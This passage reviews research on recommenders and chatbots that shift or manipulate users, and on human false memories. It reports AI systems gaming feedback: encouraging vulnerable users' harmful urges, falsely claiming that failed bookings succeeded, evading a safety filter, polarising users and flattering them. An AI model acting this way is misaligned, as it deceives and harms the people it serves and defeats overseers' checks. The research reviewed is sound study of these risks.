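*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) quantifies the effect of this knowledge with a simulated recommender. Each day, the recommender offers each user one video, chosen from 1,000 randomly generated ones, and earns a point if she watches it to the end.

Ten numbers between 0 and 1 describe each user. Five are preferences, for things like genre, storyline and characters. The other five are irrationalities, which measure how susceptible she is to tricks such as cliff-hangers and listicles. Each video has ten matching numbers. Let Δ_R be the distance between the user's preferences and the video's, and Δ_p the distance between her irrationalities and the video's tricks. The probability that she watches to the end is

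e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

so a perfect match on both counts is certain to hold her, and a mismatch on either makes her likelier to leave.

The researchers compared recommenders that started with different information about each user, and averaged the results over 150 users. The first had no information and had to learn from which videos the user finished. It generated a thousand imaginary users, weighted them by how well they fitted her viewing record, and picked the video that the weighted group was most likely to watch. A second recommender was given only her preferences, a third only her irrationalities, and a fourth all ten numbers. For comparison, an "aligned" recommender was also given all ten numbers but always chose the video closest to her preferences.

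The system that had complete information got users to watch its video about 77% of the time. The one that started with none was below 40% at first and improved as it learned. The aligned system reached only about 46%, because the video a user would enjoy most is often not the one she is most likely to finish.

To measure how much users benefited, the researchers gave each watched video a value of 10 − 100Δ_R², where zero is the value of whatever else the user might have done with her time. Tricks add nothing to this value. Users ended up at about −2.4 with the fully informed system and about +3 with the aligned one.

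Some rough arithmetic explains the negative figure. A 77% viewing rate implies that Δ_R² and Δ_p² add up to about 0.26. The formula treats them alike, so about half of that, 0.13, is a mismatch with what the user wants, and a video is worth watching only if the mismatch is below 0.1. Each watched video therefore leaves her about 3 points worse off, which comes to roughly −2.4 when she watches on 77% of days. The sign depends on constants that the researchers chose. If each unit of mismatch subtracted 50 points instead of 100, the same videos would leave her better off than not watching, though still worse off than with the aligned system.

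Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. Their simulation supports this only early on. At first, a system that knew only users' preferences achieved the same viewing rate as one that knew only their irrationalities, and users lost less with the first system. But each system then learned what it was missing from what users watched, and both ended up close to a system that knew both from the start. Withholding knowledge of people's irrationalities from a system would delay the harm, as long as the system can't infer them from clicks.

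The simulation also shows that only the aligned recommender has to distinguish wants from errors. A recommender that maximises viewing doesn't have to identify which five of the ten numbers are preferences, because the viewing formula treats all ten alike.

The users' ten numbers never change. In the earlier example's terms, the informed recommender has found the hour at which someone gives in to chocolate, but it has not given her a taste for it. To study preference shift, researchers need simulated users whose preferences can change.

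### Recommenders whose users change

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) starts from the same possibility as Russell, that a recommender can gain by making its users more predictable. The paper defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change an algorithm causes in its own incoming data. A news feed can cause it by changing what its readers like or which readers stay. An incentive to do this is "hidden" if the algorithm would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. Developers can hide it by training the algorithm only on immediate results.

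The researchers tested how well that works with a game in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains the agent half a point now but loses it one point in the next round. An agent trained only on the current round's reward should defect every time, and with ordinary training it did. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method that trains many copies of a system side by side and, at intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate with their future selves. Each agent was still trained only on the current round's reward, but those that had cooperated earlier were in a better position at selection, so the selection favoured long-term investment.

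They then built a toy news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender predicts which article she will click, and it puts one article at the top. Two rules change the readers. If type *x* sees an article of type *y* at the top,

loyalty of *x* ← loyalty of *x* + 0.03 × (interest of *x* in *y*)

interest of *x* in *y* ← interest of *x* in *y* + 0.003

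The simulation then rescales that type's interests, so a growing interest in one topic shrinks the others. More loyal types visit more often.

The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. Over 20 trials, population-based training made it more accurate and made readers' interests drift faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, typically leaving a single type after a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only once accuracy passed 60%. Below that, population-based training was associated with less drift than ordinary training, which suggests that a recommender has to predict clicks fairly well before changing its audience can improve its performance.

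In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) looked for a strategy that looks more deliberate. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it has learned to make a different recommendation from the one it would have learned if recommendations could not affect preferences.

Their recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earns a point per click. Each simulated user is defined by three probabilities, one for clicking each type of article. The "strong left" user, for example, clicks 40% of left-wing articles, 10% of centrist ones and 10% of right-wing ones. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, her probability of clicking left-wing ones is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. Left-wing articles have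 the corresponding effect on right-wing users' probability of clicking right-wing ones. (The paper caps the probability at 0.75 in its main text and 1.0 in its appendix.) Centrists don't change. The researchers trained the recommender on five such users with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation.

With left-wing users, the trained recommender showed centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they did click. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed centrists what they already liked. The same phases appeared with users who were not in the training data.

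For the strong left user, showing seven right-wing articles in place of left-wing ones loses about 2.1 expected clicks. If those articles push her to the lower cap of 0.75, which would take a rise of about 9% per article, fifteen left-wing articles afterwards bring in 5.25 more clicks than before, more than making up for that loss.

A simple rule that recommended at random for the first ten articles, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards to the trained recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy when a safer one would have done about as well. But ten random articles include about three from the opposing side, so the simple rule also polarises users a little. That makes it a poor stand-in for a recommender that leaves people alone. The centrists are a better control, since nothing the recommender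 does can change them, and it did not use the polarising strategy on them.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) investigated whether a company could detect such effects before releasing a recommender. Their simulated users drift towards tastes that would make them enjoy their feeds more. Someone whose feed is mostly football would enjoy it more if she liked football, so her preferences move that way, though her current tastes limit the shift. The researchers represented each preference as a direction on a circle and started everyone near 130°. They also made users choose more predictably when their tastes lie near 80° or 270°, which builds in the premise about predictable clickers from Russell, a co-author of the paper.

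Researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and used reinforcement learning to train another to maximise long-term engagement. They then used three standards to score the content that users chose.

| Preferences used for scoring | Immediate engagement | Long-run engagement |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own at each moment | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Her initial ones | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Those she would have had with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 |

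The long-run recommender pushed users into one small region of the circle, and the other recommender did the same to a lesser degree. Judged on engagement alone, the long-run recommender would have looked better. But the choices it led users to make had slightly negative value by the standards they started with, or by those they would have developed without it.

A real company can't see its users' preferences, so the researchers trained a neural network to infer them from users' choices and predict how a new recommender would change them. The training data was 7,500 records of simulated users, each ten choices long. The network's predictions came close to those of a method that knew the true rules. It was less accurate on the long-run recommender, which it scored at +1.28 by users' initial preferences and +2.05 by the random-feed standard, when both true figures were negative. It still ranked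 that recommender below one trained with a penalty on induced shifts. An audit like this might be good enough to choose between two systems, but these figures suggest it could approve a harmful one.

The network also relies on an assumption about how people choose given what they like, which the researchers supply by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that someone has to supply such an assumption. The network still predicted well when the researchers made the assumption somewhat inaccurate, though they tested only one kind of error.

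### How much of the result the researchers wrote in

An obvious objection is that these simulations assume what they set out to show, because the researchers wrote rules by which content changes users and then found recommenders changing users by those rules. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the shift in their news site occurs "by construction", and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate.

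The objection succeeds against any claim about how much real people change, but it is weaker against claims about the algorithms. Readers of the toy news site followed the same rules whether or not the recommender had population-based training, so the rules alone can't explain why the readers drifted further when it did. Nobody programmed the political recommender with the rule that opposing articles polarise people. It had to learn that filling a quarter of a session with articles its user disliked would increase its reward later.

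The two simulations assume opposite reactions to what users are shown. On the news site, showing someone an article always makes her like that kind of article more. In the political simulation, showing a left-wing user a right-wing article makes her like left-wing ones more. The recommenders exploited both reactions. The simulations therefore give good evidence that a learning algorithm will find a way to change its users if one is available, but no evidence about which ways exist in real people.

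Some modellers have tried to base their rules on psychology. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) builds on the mere-exposure effect, in which people like things more as they become familiar. It cites research on advertising and audiovisual content in which each additional exposure raised people's ratings by an average of 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. These results support the direction of the news site's rule, but the size of the effect varies almost sevenfold depending on how the item is presented. The paper also models hedonic adaptation, in which people respond less to things as they get used to them. The news site model leaves out this kind of boredom, which would reduce the later gains from showing users a single topic.

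Recent simulations often use language models to simulate users, instead of hand-written rules. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), networks of 100 such users became more polarised with recommendations than when they interacted only with their neighbours. The difference ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 on the paper's measure, depending on the recommender. But recommendations also gave users more content per step, and the difference shrank when the researchers matched the amount, so some of the effect evidently came from users seeing more content.

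Simulations that use language models also contain hidden rules. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026), researchers told the language model to make low-activity simulated users highly active, without changing their stated tastes. The active versions kept watching deep into the list of recommendations, where the items suited them less and less. Anyone looking only at the viewing record would have concluded that their tastes had broadened. Hidden rules like this are harder to deal with than an explicit equation, which a reader can inspect and disagree with.

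*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that experiments on live platforms, unlike simulations, observe real people, but usually for a short time and only as far as the platform allows. Simulations are better suited to showing what could happen over long periods than to estimating how often it happens.

### When a user can steer the system back

In most of these models, users accept whatever the recommender gives them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to stop their preferences from drifting too far. Real people do this when they skip a video they would have enjoyed because they don't want to be shown more videos like it.

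Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out mathematically when such resistance is worthwhile. In one example, someone at work opens a music app wanting calm music. She also loves a certain singer, whose songs distract her. Her deliberate side decides whether to start playing the app's suggestion, but her impulsive side then decides how long she listens. She listens longer to the singer. The app maximises listening time and personalises its suggestions according to what she accepts.

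If she always accepts, the app has no reason to offer calm music. To change that, she has to refuse the singer so often that offering calm music leads to more listening time. If she listens to the singer for 20 minutes and calm music for 10, she must accept the singer less than half the time.

Even that won't be enough if people like her are rare, because the app's starting guess will reflect everyone else. She then has to refuse the singer outright until the app works out what kind of listener she is. Suppose calm music is worth 10 points to her and the singer 8. Refusing costs her 8 points now and gains her 2 at every later step. Shirali shows that it is worthwhile only if the number of steps she effectively looks ahead exceeds

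r(calm) ÷ (r(calm) − r(singer)) = 10 ÷ (10 − 8) = 5

A user who looks less far ahead accepts the singer every time, which is the outcome the app's objective favors. The closer the two options are in value to a user, the further ahead she must look to avoid this.

A button that lets her register disinterest with a little extra effort, such as one more click, makes this easier because she no longer has to give up all the singer's songs. If pressing it takes away half a point, the threshold in this example falls from 5 steps to 3.25. By Shirali's formula, a button that takes less effort lowers the threshold further, so a company that wanted to help could do so with a very small change to its interface.

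The model assumes that users know what each option is worth to them, that the app knows how every type of user behaves, and that users' interests stay fixed within a session. Adding the mere-exposure effect makes the picture less hopeful. If hearing the singer every day raised the value of those songs to the user from 8 to 9.5, the foresight she needed to resist them would rise from 5 steps to 20, although she would also have less reason to resist.

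## Language models trained on users' approval

Unlike a recommender, which chooses from existing items, a chatbot writes its own replies, so it has far more ways to please a user, including ways its developers never thought of. When developers train it on users' ratings, they select among those ways by how much people like the results.

A language model can answer the same message in many ways because it picks each word partly at random. Users give some of the answers a thumbs-up. Developers then make answers like those more probable, either directly from the ratings or through a second model that predicts approval. They release the adjusted model, collect new ratings and repeat the process.

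Suppose 5% of a model's answers flatter the user, and users approve of 60% of the flattering answers but only 40% of the rest. If each round of training teaches the model to imitate its approved answers, the odds of flattery grow by a factor of 1.5 (60 ÷ 40) each round. After eight rounds, 57% of its answers are flattering, even though nobody asked for flattery or had to notice that users liked it. Real training is more constrained, since developers usually limit how far a model can drift from its starting point and add other rewards, such as for safety.

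Deception can arise in the same way, because users rate only what they can see. If an assistant fails to book a flight and the user can't tell, a false confirmation will earn a better rating than the truth. Dependence is more likely if developers instead count a reply as good when the user keeps talking, because a reply that leaves her needing another conversation then scores higher than one that solves her problem.

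### A model trained on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on users' approval could corrupt a well-behaved model. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training, and gave it about 128,000 opening situations. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers retrained the chatbot, using the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones.

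| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to an urge, such as drinking, gambling or theft | Encourage it and leave out the harm |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or a table, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, or put the user off booking |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
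| Political questions | Holds a political view | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful.

In the first version of the therapy setting, every user rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful urges. This is unrealistic, so the researchers made only 2% of users vulnerable in this way. Each conversation began with notes about the user, and the notes on vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged the harmful urges of those users and gave everyone else sound advice. It still targeted the vulnerable users when the notes no longer called them gullible.

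A model earns more reward by telling the two groups apart than by treating everyone alike, because no single reply pleases both. Treating the groups differently also makes the harm hard to find. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations from this set would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data made little difference in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the deception changed form. The filter removed the lies and left subtler replies as the best-rated ones. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really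 wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Standard tests did not reliably expose the problem either. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on public tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, their scores did not differ. Adding safety examples improved the test scores, but the models still gave harmful therapy advice, so a developer who relied on the scores would have thought the safeguard had worked.

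The researchers invented the users who reward harm, so the experiment can't show how common such people are. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because its users enjoy the harmful action and then rate the conversation more highly. But the model learned on its own, by trial and error, to treat vulnerable users differently, in conversations of only one or two exchanges. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse.

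Most of these users did not develop new desires. The gambler already wanted to gamble, and the model learned to agree with him because doing so earned his approval. Williams and colleagues therefore chose the term "feedback gaming" over the established "feedback tampering", which suggests deeper and more lasting changes in people's preferences.

### Hearts, farewells and engagement

Companies have also trained chatbots on the reactions of real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Meta's AI assistant, whose users can attach a heart to a reply. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and added its predictions to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then ran an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns people different versions of a product and compares their behavior. Each version received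 at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Aggressive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressively trained model learned this association and started saying goodbye for no reason, in one case to a user who had typed gibberish. Both trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Meta had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the assistant, so it clearly did not intend to train a model to end conversations early.

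The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where the more cheerful tone presumably mattered most. Users left hearts on roughly one message in a thousand, so a 28% increase means only about three more hearts per 10,000 messages. The researchers say that helpfulness was maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the score from their own helpfulness model.

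Another Meta team worked on chatbots with invented characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and made engagement the explicit goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. Seven of the eight released to the public increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbots and 19.4% in the amount of use per user.

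This team decided against using thumbs-up predictions as a direct training reward. Users tended not to give a thumbs-up when a chatbot asked a useful clarifying question, but to give one at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. The team used the predictions only to help choose training examples, and relied mainly on paid annotators who judged which of two replies was more engaging.

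A reward based on annotators' choices could still go wrong. For version 12, one reward model scored the new replies above the old ones 70.7% of the time, but chatbot use fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard against a faulty predictor, and afterwards aimed to keep the new replies' win rate below 65%. The limit keeps a faulty predictor from lowering engagement, but it doesn't protect users from a chatbot that is engaging in a way they would regret.

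### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. According to OpenAI, these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company believes the ratings probably made the shift worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI had the data to make an informed diagnosis, but it called that diagnosis early and published no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from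 that of the other changes.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The A/B test could not have shown whether the model was sycophantic, because it relied on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

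In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but not with Ruth's cooking assistant, which earned its five stars in month six by changing what she expected of it.

### How much people's ratings favour agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found at most a modest preference for agreeable replies in three collections of human ratings. The researchers used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user and to judge whether agreement was appropriate. In Anthropic's widely used HH-RLHF collection, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the rest, the two replies were equally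 agreeable. In Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points.

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But when users made unsound moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable reply had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. The preference evidently depends a good deal on who rates the replies and what they think they are judging.

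Even a modest preference can matter if training acts on it repeatedly. Excluding ties, raters in HH-RLHF preferred the more agreeable reply about 1.4 times as often as the less agreeable one, close to the ratio of 1.5 in the flattery example. Some of that agreement was deserved, so the ratio for flattery alone must be measured separately. A model might still learn more crudely that agreement is rewarded, whether or not it is deserved.

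Companies also use AI judges to rate replies, and the judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges told to value qualities such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with those values played down. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, so other instructions might have a smaller effect.

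They found a larger effect without further training. Putting a profile of the user just before her question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models. A past conversation that revealed a different person's character also raised it, while a long stretch of impersonal text lowered it slightly. Some of the effect therefore comes from personal context in general rather than from tailoring replies to the user. This fits OpenAI's observation that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

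Users may also fail to notice that a reply is manipulative. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily spotted invasions of privacy and commercial bias, but often took flattery and politeness for ordinary helpfulness. A few preferred manipulative replies they had recognised, because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. The study is too small to show how common this is, but it suggests why telling people about manipulation might not stop them from rewarding it.

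### Whether the steering works on people

The training experiments show what models learn to write. Researchers studying how such replies affect people have mostly skipped this training and instead instructed a model to pursue a hidden aim.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The first tried to help. The second had a hidden aim of steering people to a particular harmful option. It would score 100 points for success and none if the person preferred the best option. The third had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics. All three had information about the participant's personality.

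Participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each case had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants scored each option out of 10, talked with the assistant for at least ten turns, and then scored the options again.

For purchases, the odds that someone rated the hidden option above the best one were 5.2 times as high with the manipulative assistant as with the helpful one. For emotional problems, they were 5.5 times as high. If 10% of people had preferred the hidden option with the helpful assistant, a ratio of 5.2 would mean that about 37% preferred it with the manipulative one. With the tactics added, the ratios were 8.0 and 5.7, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the tactics made the assistant more effective overall.

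Participants judged on behalf of an imaginary person whose needs the researchers had written out. A participant who recommended the wrong fitness tracker had made a worse judgement, but none of their own desires were at stake. The experiment also excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions, so it provides little evidence about the vulnerable minority in the therapy simulations.

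*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The model had a hidden goal in one of three areas: public policy, investment or health supplements. In one condition, the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A third group of participants read one-sided information cards instead. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. They learned only at the end that the petitions and investments were fictitious.

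The model was most effective on investments, where talking to it changed more minds than reading the cards did and led more people to stake their bonus. It was less effective on policy. On health, people who talked to the model without manipulative instructions were less likely to become more confident in their initial view than people who read the cards. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so a company that tests a model in one country can't assume it will have the same effect elsewhere.

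In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative technique when the instructions called for them, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. Yet people usually changed their minds about equally often in both conditions. Appeals to fear and guilt were even correlated with less success, though the model may have used them on people who were already resisting. As in the smaller experiment, having a hidden goal seems to have mattered more than using recognised tactics. A company that monitors its chatbot by counting manipulative phrases could therefore miss much of its influence on users.

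Not all of that influence was manipulation. A participant might change her mind because the model's argument was good, or because a conversation held her attention better than a set of cards did, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy".

Google DeepMind (2026) uses these evaluations to test its models, and has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, rather than under misalignment. That category fits cases where a person sets out to manipulate others with a chatbot, but no one set out to do so with the models that Williams's team trained.

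### A changed decision and a changed desire

Neither experiment on people can show whether anyone's desires changed for long, because both took their final measurements soon after the conversation. The A/B tests of the character chatbots lasted a week, but the chatbots were available throughout. To apply Russell's test of removing the influence, researchers would have to ask people about the fitness tracker again a month later, without the assistant.

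Even a choice that persisted might rest on a false belief. Suppose an assistant persuades a woman to choose a cheap tracker without mentioning that it needs a paid subscription. A month later she still wants it. If she loses interest when she learns about the fee, the assistant misled her about the tracker but didn't change what she wanted from one. If she knows about the fee and still wants a tracker she would once have rejected at that price, her desire has probably changed. Such a change is more likely when a user becomes attached to a chatbot that seeks a relationship than when she makes a single choice between products, because attachment can build up over many conversations.

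## Experiments on memory

Ruth can't taste tonight's risotto before deciding whether to cook it, so she goes by what she remembers of earlier ones. *Possibilities for Maintaining Appetite in Recovering COVID-19 Patients* includes accounts from people whose appetite depended on such memories. One woman couldn't taste her spaghetti bolognese, but said "it still did something for me" because she knew she used to like it. Another said she had to remember how a food tasted or she would not like it. These are a few accounts of an unusual condition, but they suggest that remembering a pleasure can sustain a desire after the pleasure has gone.

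Memory is also open to influence. Psychologists call it reconstructive because a person rebuilds an event each time she recalls it, and her attitudes, expectations and later conversations can change what she remembers. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reviews the classic evidence. People who had watched a film of a car accident gave different estimates of the speed depending on the verb in the question. In another experiment, 25% of participants came to report a false childhood memory of getting lost in a shopping mall, and a larger replication found 35%. A pooled analysis of eight such studies found a rate of 30%, which rose to 46% when the researchers included details about the person's own life and asked her to imagine the event, without showing her a photograph of it.

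### Invented memories of food

In 2005, Bernstein, Laney, Morris and Loftus tested whether a false memory could put someone off a food. *The Consequences of False Memories for Food Preferences and Choices* (Bernstein and Loftus, 2009) describes the method, which later experiments mostly copied. Participants fill in questionnaires about food and their childhood. A week later, the researchers show them a profile that a computer supposedly generated from their answers. Most of the items would be true of many children, such as feeling happy about chocolate birthday cake, but one is invented, such as getting sick after eating a hard-boiled egg. Participants answer questions that make them think about the invented item, and then rate foods again.

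Those who came to believe the story said they liked the food less than people who had never heard it. Up to 40% believed a version about strawberry ice cream. But the method failed with two common foods. Participants did not believe that chocolate chip cookies had made them ill, and although they believed it about potato chips, they didn't avoid them afterwards. Bernstein and Loftus point out that real food aversions also tend to form around unfamiliar foods. Someone who has enjoyed potato chips hundreds of times has many pleasant memories to weigh against the invented one.

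False memories of enjoying a food can also make people want it more. *Healthier Eating Could Be Just a False Memory Away* reports two experiments with 231 people, in which researchers suggested to participants that they had loved asparagus as children. Those who believed the suggestion liked asparagus more, were more eager to order it in a restaurant and would pay more for it in a shop. Bernstein and Loftus report that training people to associate asparagus and other foods with words such as "love" or "hate" did not change their ratings, so the story about the past seems to have had an effect that association alone did not.

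Participants might still have guessed what the researchers hoped to see and rated the foods accordingly. Geraerts, Bernstein and colleagues (2008), in *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, therefore served real sandwiches. They told 120 of 180 students that egg salad had made them ill as children, and 41 came to believe it, though only three of those reported a memory of it. Straight afterwards, believers and non-believers both ate fewer egg-salad sandwiches than the control group. The reminder of food poisoning evidently put people off for the moment. Four months later, in what looked like an unrelated taste test at another laboratory, only the believers still ate less egg salad than the control group, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. They ate as much of everything else as the control group did.

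The long-term result is less certain because the researchers chose at random who heard the story, but not who believed it. Someone who never much liked egg salad may find it easier to believe that it once made her ill. *Personalized and not general suggestion produces false autobiographical memories and suggestion-consistent behavior* (Scoboria, Mazzoni and colleagues, 2012) avoided this problem by comparing people according to what they were told. Some of the 122 participants read a report, supposedly based on their own questionnaires, indicating that contaminated peach yogurt had made them ill as children. Others read a fake health alert saying that it had made many people ill. Some read both and some neither. The personal report made people eat less peach yogurt, but not less of other flavours, and the effect was as strong after a month as after a week. The general alert had no effect.

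However, an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers combined the personal and general stories, and participants ate less yogurt of every flavour without coming to believe they had been ill. Researchers therefore disagree about whether a suggestion must change someone's beliefs about her past to change what she eats.

Bernstein, Scoboria and Arnold (2015), in *The consequences of suggesting false childhood food events*, pooled eight of the food experiments, with 1,369 participants, and measured each link in the chain. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, hearing the suggestion had an effect of 0.24 on belief, and the change in belief was related to preference at 0.26. Multiplying the two gives the effect that the suggestion should have on preference if it works entirely through belief:

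0.24 × 0.26 ≈ 0.06

That matches the total effect observed, which is tiny, at roughly an eighth of a standard deviation. The larger effects in the individual studies come from the minority who believed the story. Believing the story without remembering the event changed preferences about as much as a false memory did, and stories of loving a food changed them more than stories of getting sick. But participants reported their beliefs and preferences in the same session, so some may have been keeping their answers consistent.

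Even "believers" may be too strong a word. The review *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* found that participants' confidence in invented events rarely rose past the midpoint of the scale. Many may only have become less sure that the event hadn't happened. If so, a person's preferences can shift before she believes the event happened.

As with the fitness tracker, the students' avoidance may have depended only on a false belief. Researchers could test this by telling them the truth and then offering them another sandwich. *Unringing the bell* reports successfully debriefing people after a false-memory study. It also describes an earlier method in which researchers reminded participants that a "memory" can come from a photograph or a relative's story, and explained how recall works. Geraerts and colleagues debriefed their students only after the last meal, so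 nobody knows whether the aversion would have continued once the students stopped believing the false memory.

### Misremembering one's own choices

People also work out what they like from what they remember choosing. Johansson, Hall and colleagues exploited this in experiments on what they called choice blindness. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes the original 2005 experiment, in which participants saw pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the face they found more attractive. The researchers then handed back the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On some trials, they secretly handed over the other one instead, and participants could be led to explain why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

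Such a swap can alter what people later remember. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers altered some of participants' questionnaire answers and later asked the same questions again. When participants had missed an alteration, they changed their answer in its direction 68% of the time, whereas they changed only 19% of the unaltered answers. The gap probably overstates the effect, because people are more likely to miss an alteration when they were unsure of their original answer, and they would change more of those answers anyway.

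*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues against treating choice blindness as a kind of forgetting. It cites a field study in which witnesses chose someone from a line-up and the researchers later switched that choice. Witnesses who noticed the switch at once had been no more accurate in their original choice than those who missed it. A good memory of a recent choice may therefore offer little protection against a false account of it.

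To test whether a false belief about a choice changes what a person likes, researchers have to rule out the possibility that the choice revealed a taste the person already had. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan led participants to think they were choosing between options that flashed past too quickly to see. The options were actually dummies, so the choice couldn't reflect anyone's taste. Participants still liked an option more after supposedly choosing it, but not if they thought a computer had made the choice.

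If this laboratory effect carries over to AI systems that act on people's behalf, an assistant that picks a restaurant and later calls it "the place you chose" could make the user like it more. The user may have trouble objecting if they don't remember who chose it. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote them out, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, they were worse at remembering which work was theirs if they had used AI. They did worst when they had produced only the idea or only the text and the chatbot had produced the other, and they tended to be overconfident in their answers.

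### Chatbots and pictures that create false memories

Chan and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, working with Loftus, tested whether AI can create false memories more effectively than older methods. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and then divided them into four groups of 50. One group answered no questions. The other three answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail, such as a mention of the robbers' car when the robbers had arrived on foot. One of these groups took a written survey, another answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and the third answered a chatbot running on GPT-4 that also commented on each answer.

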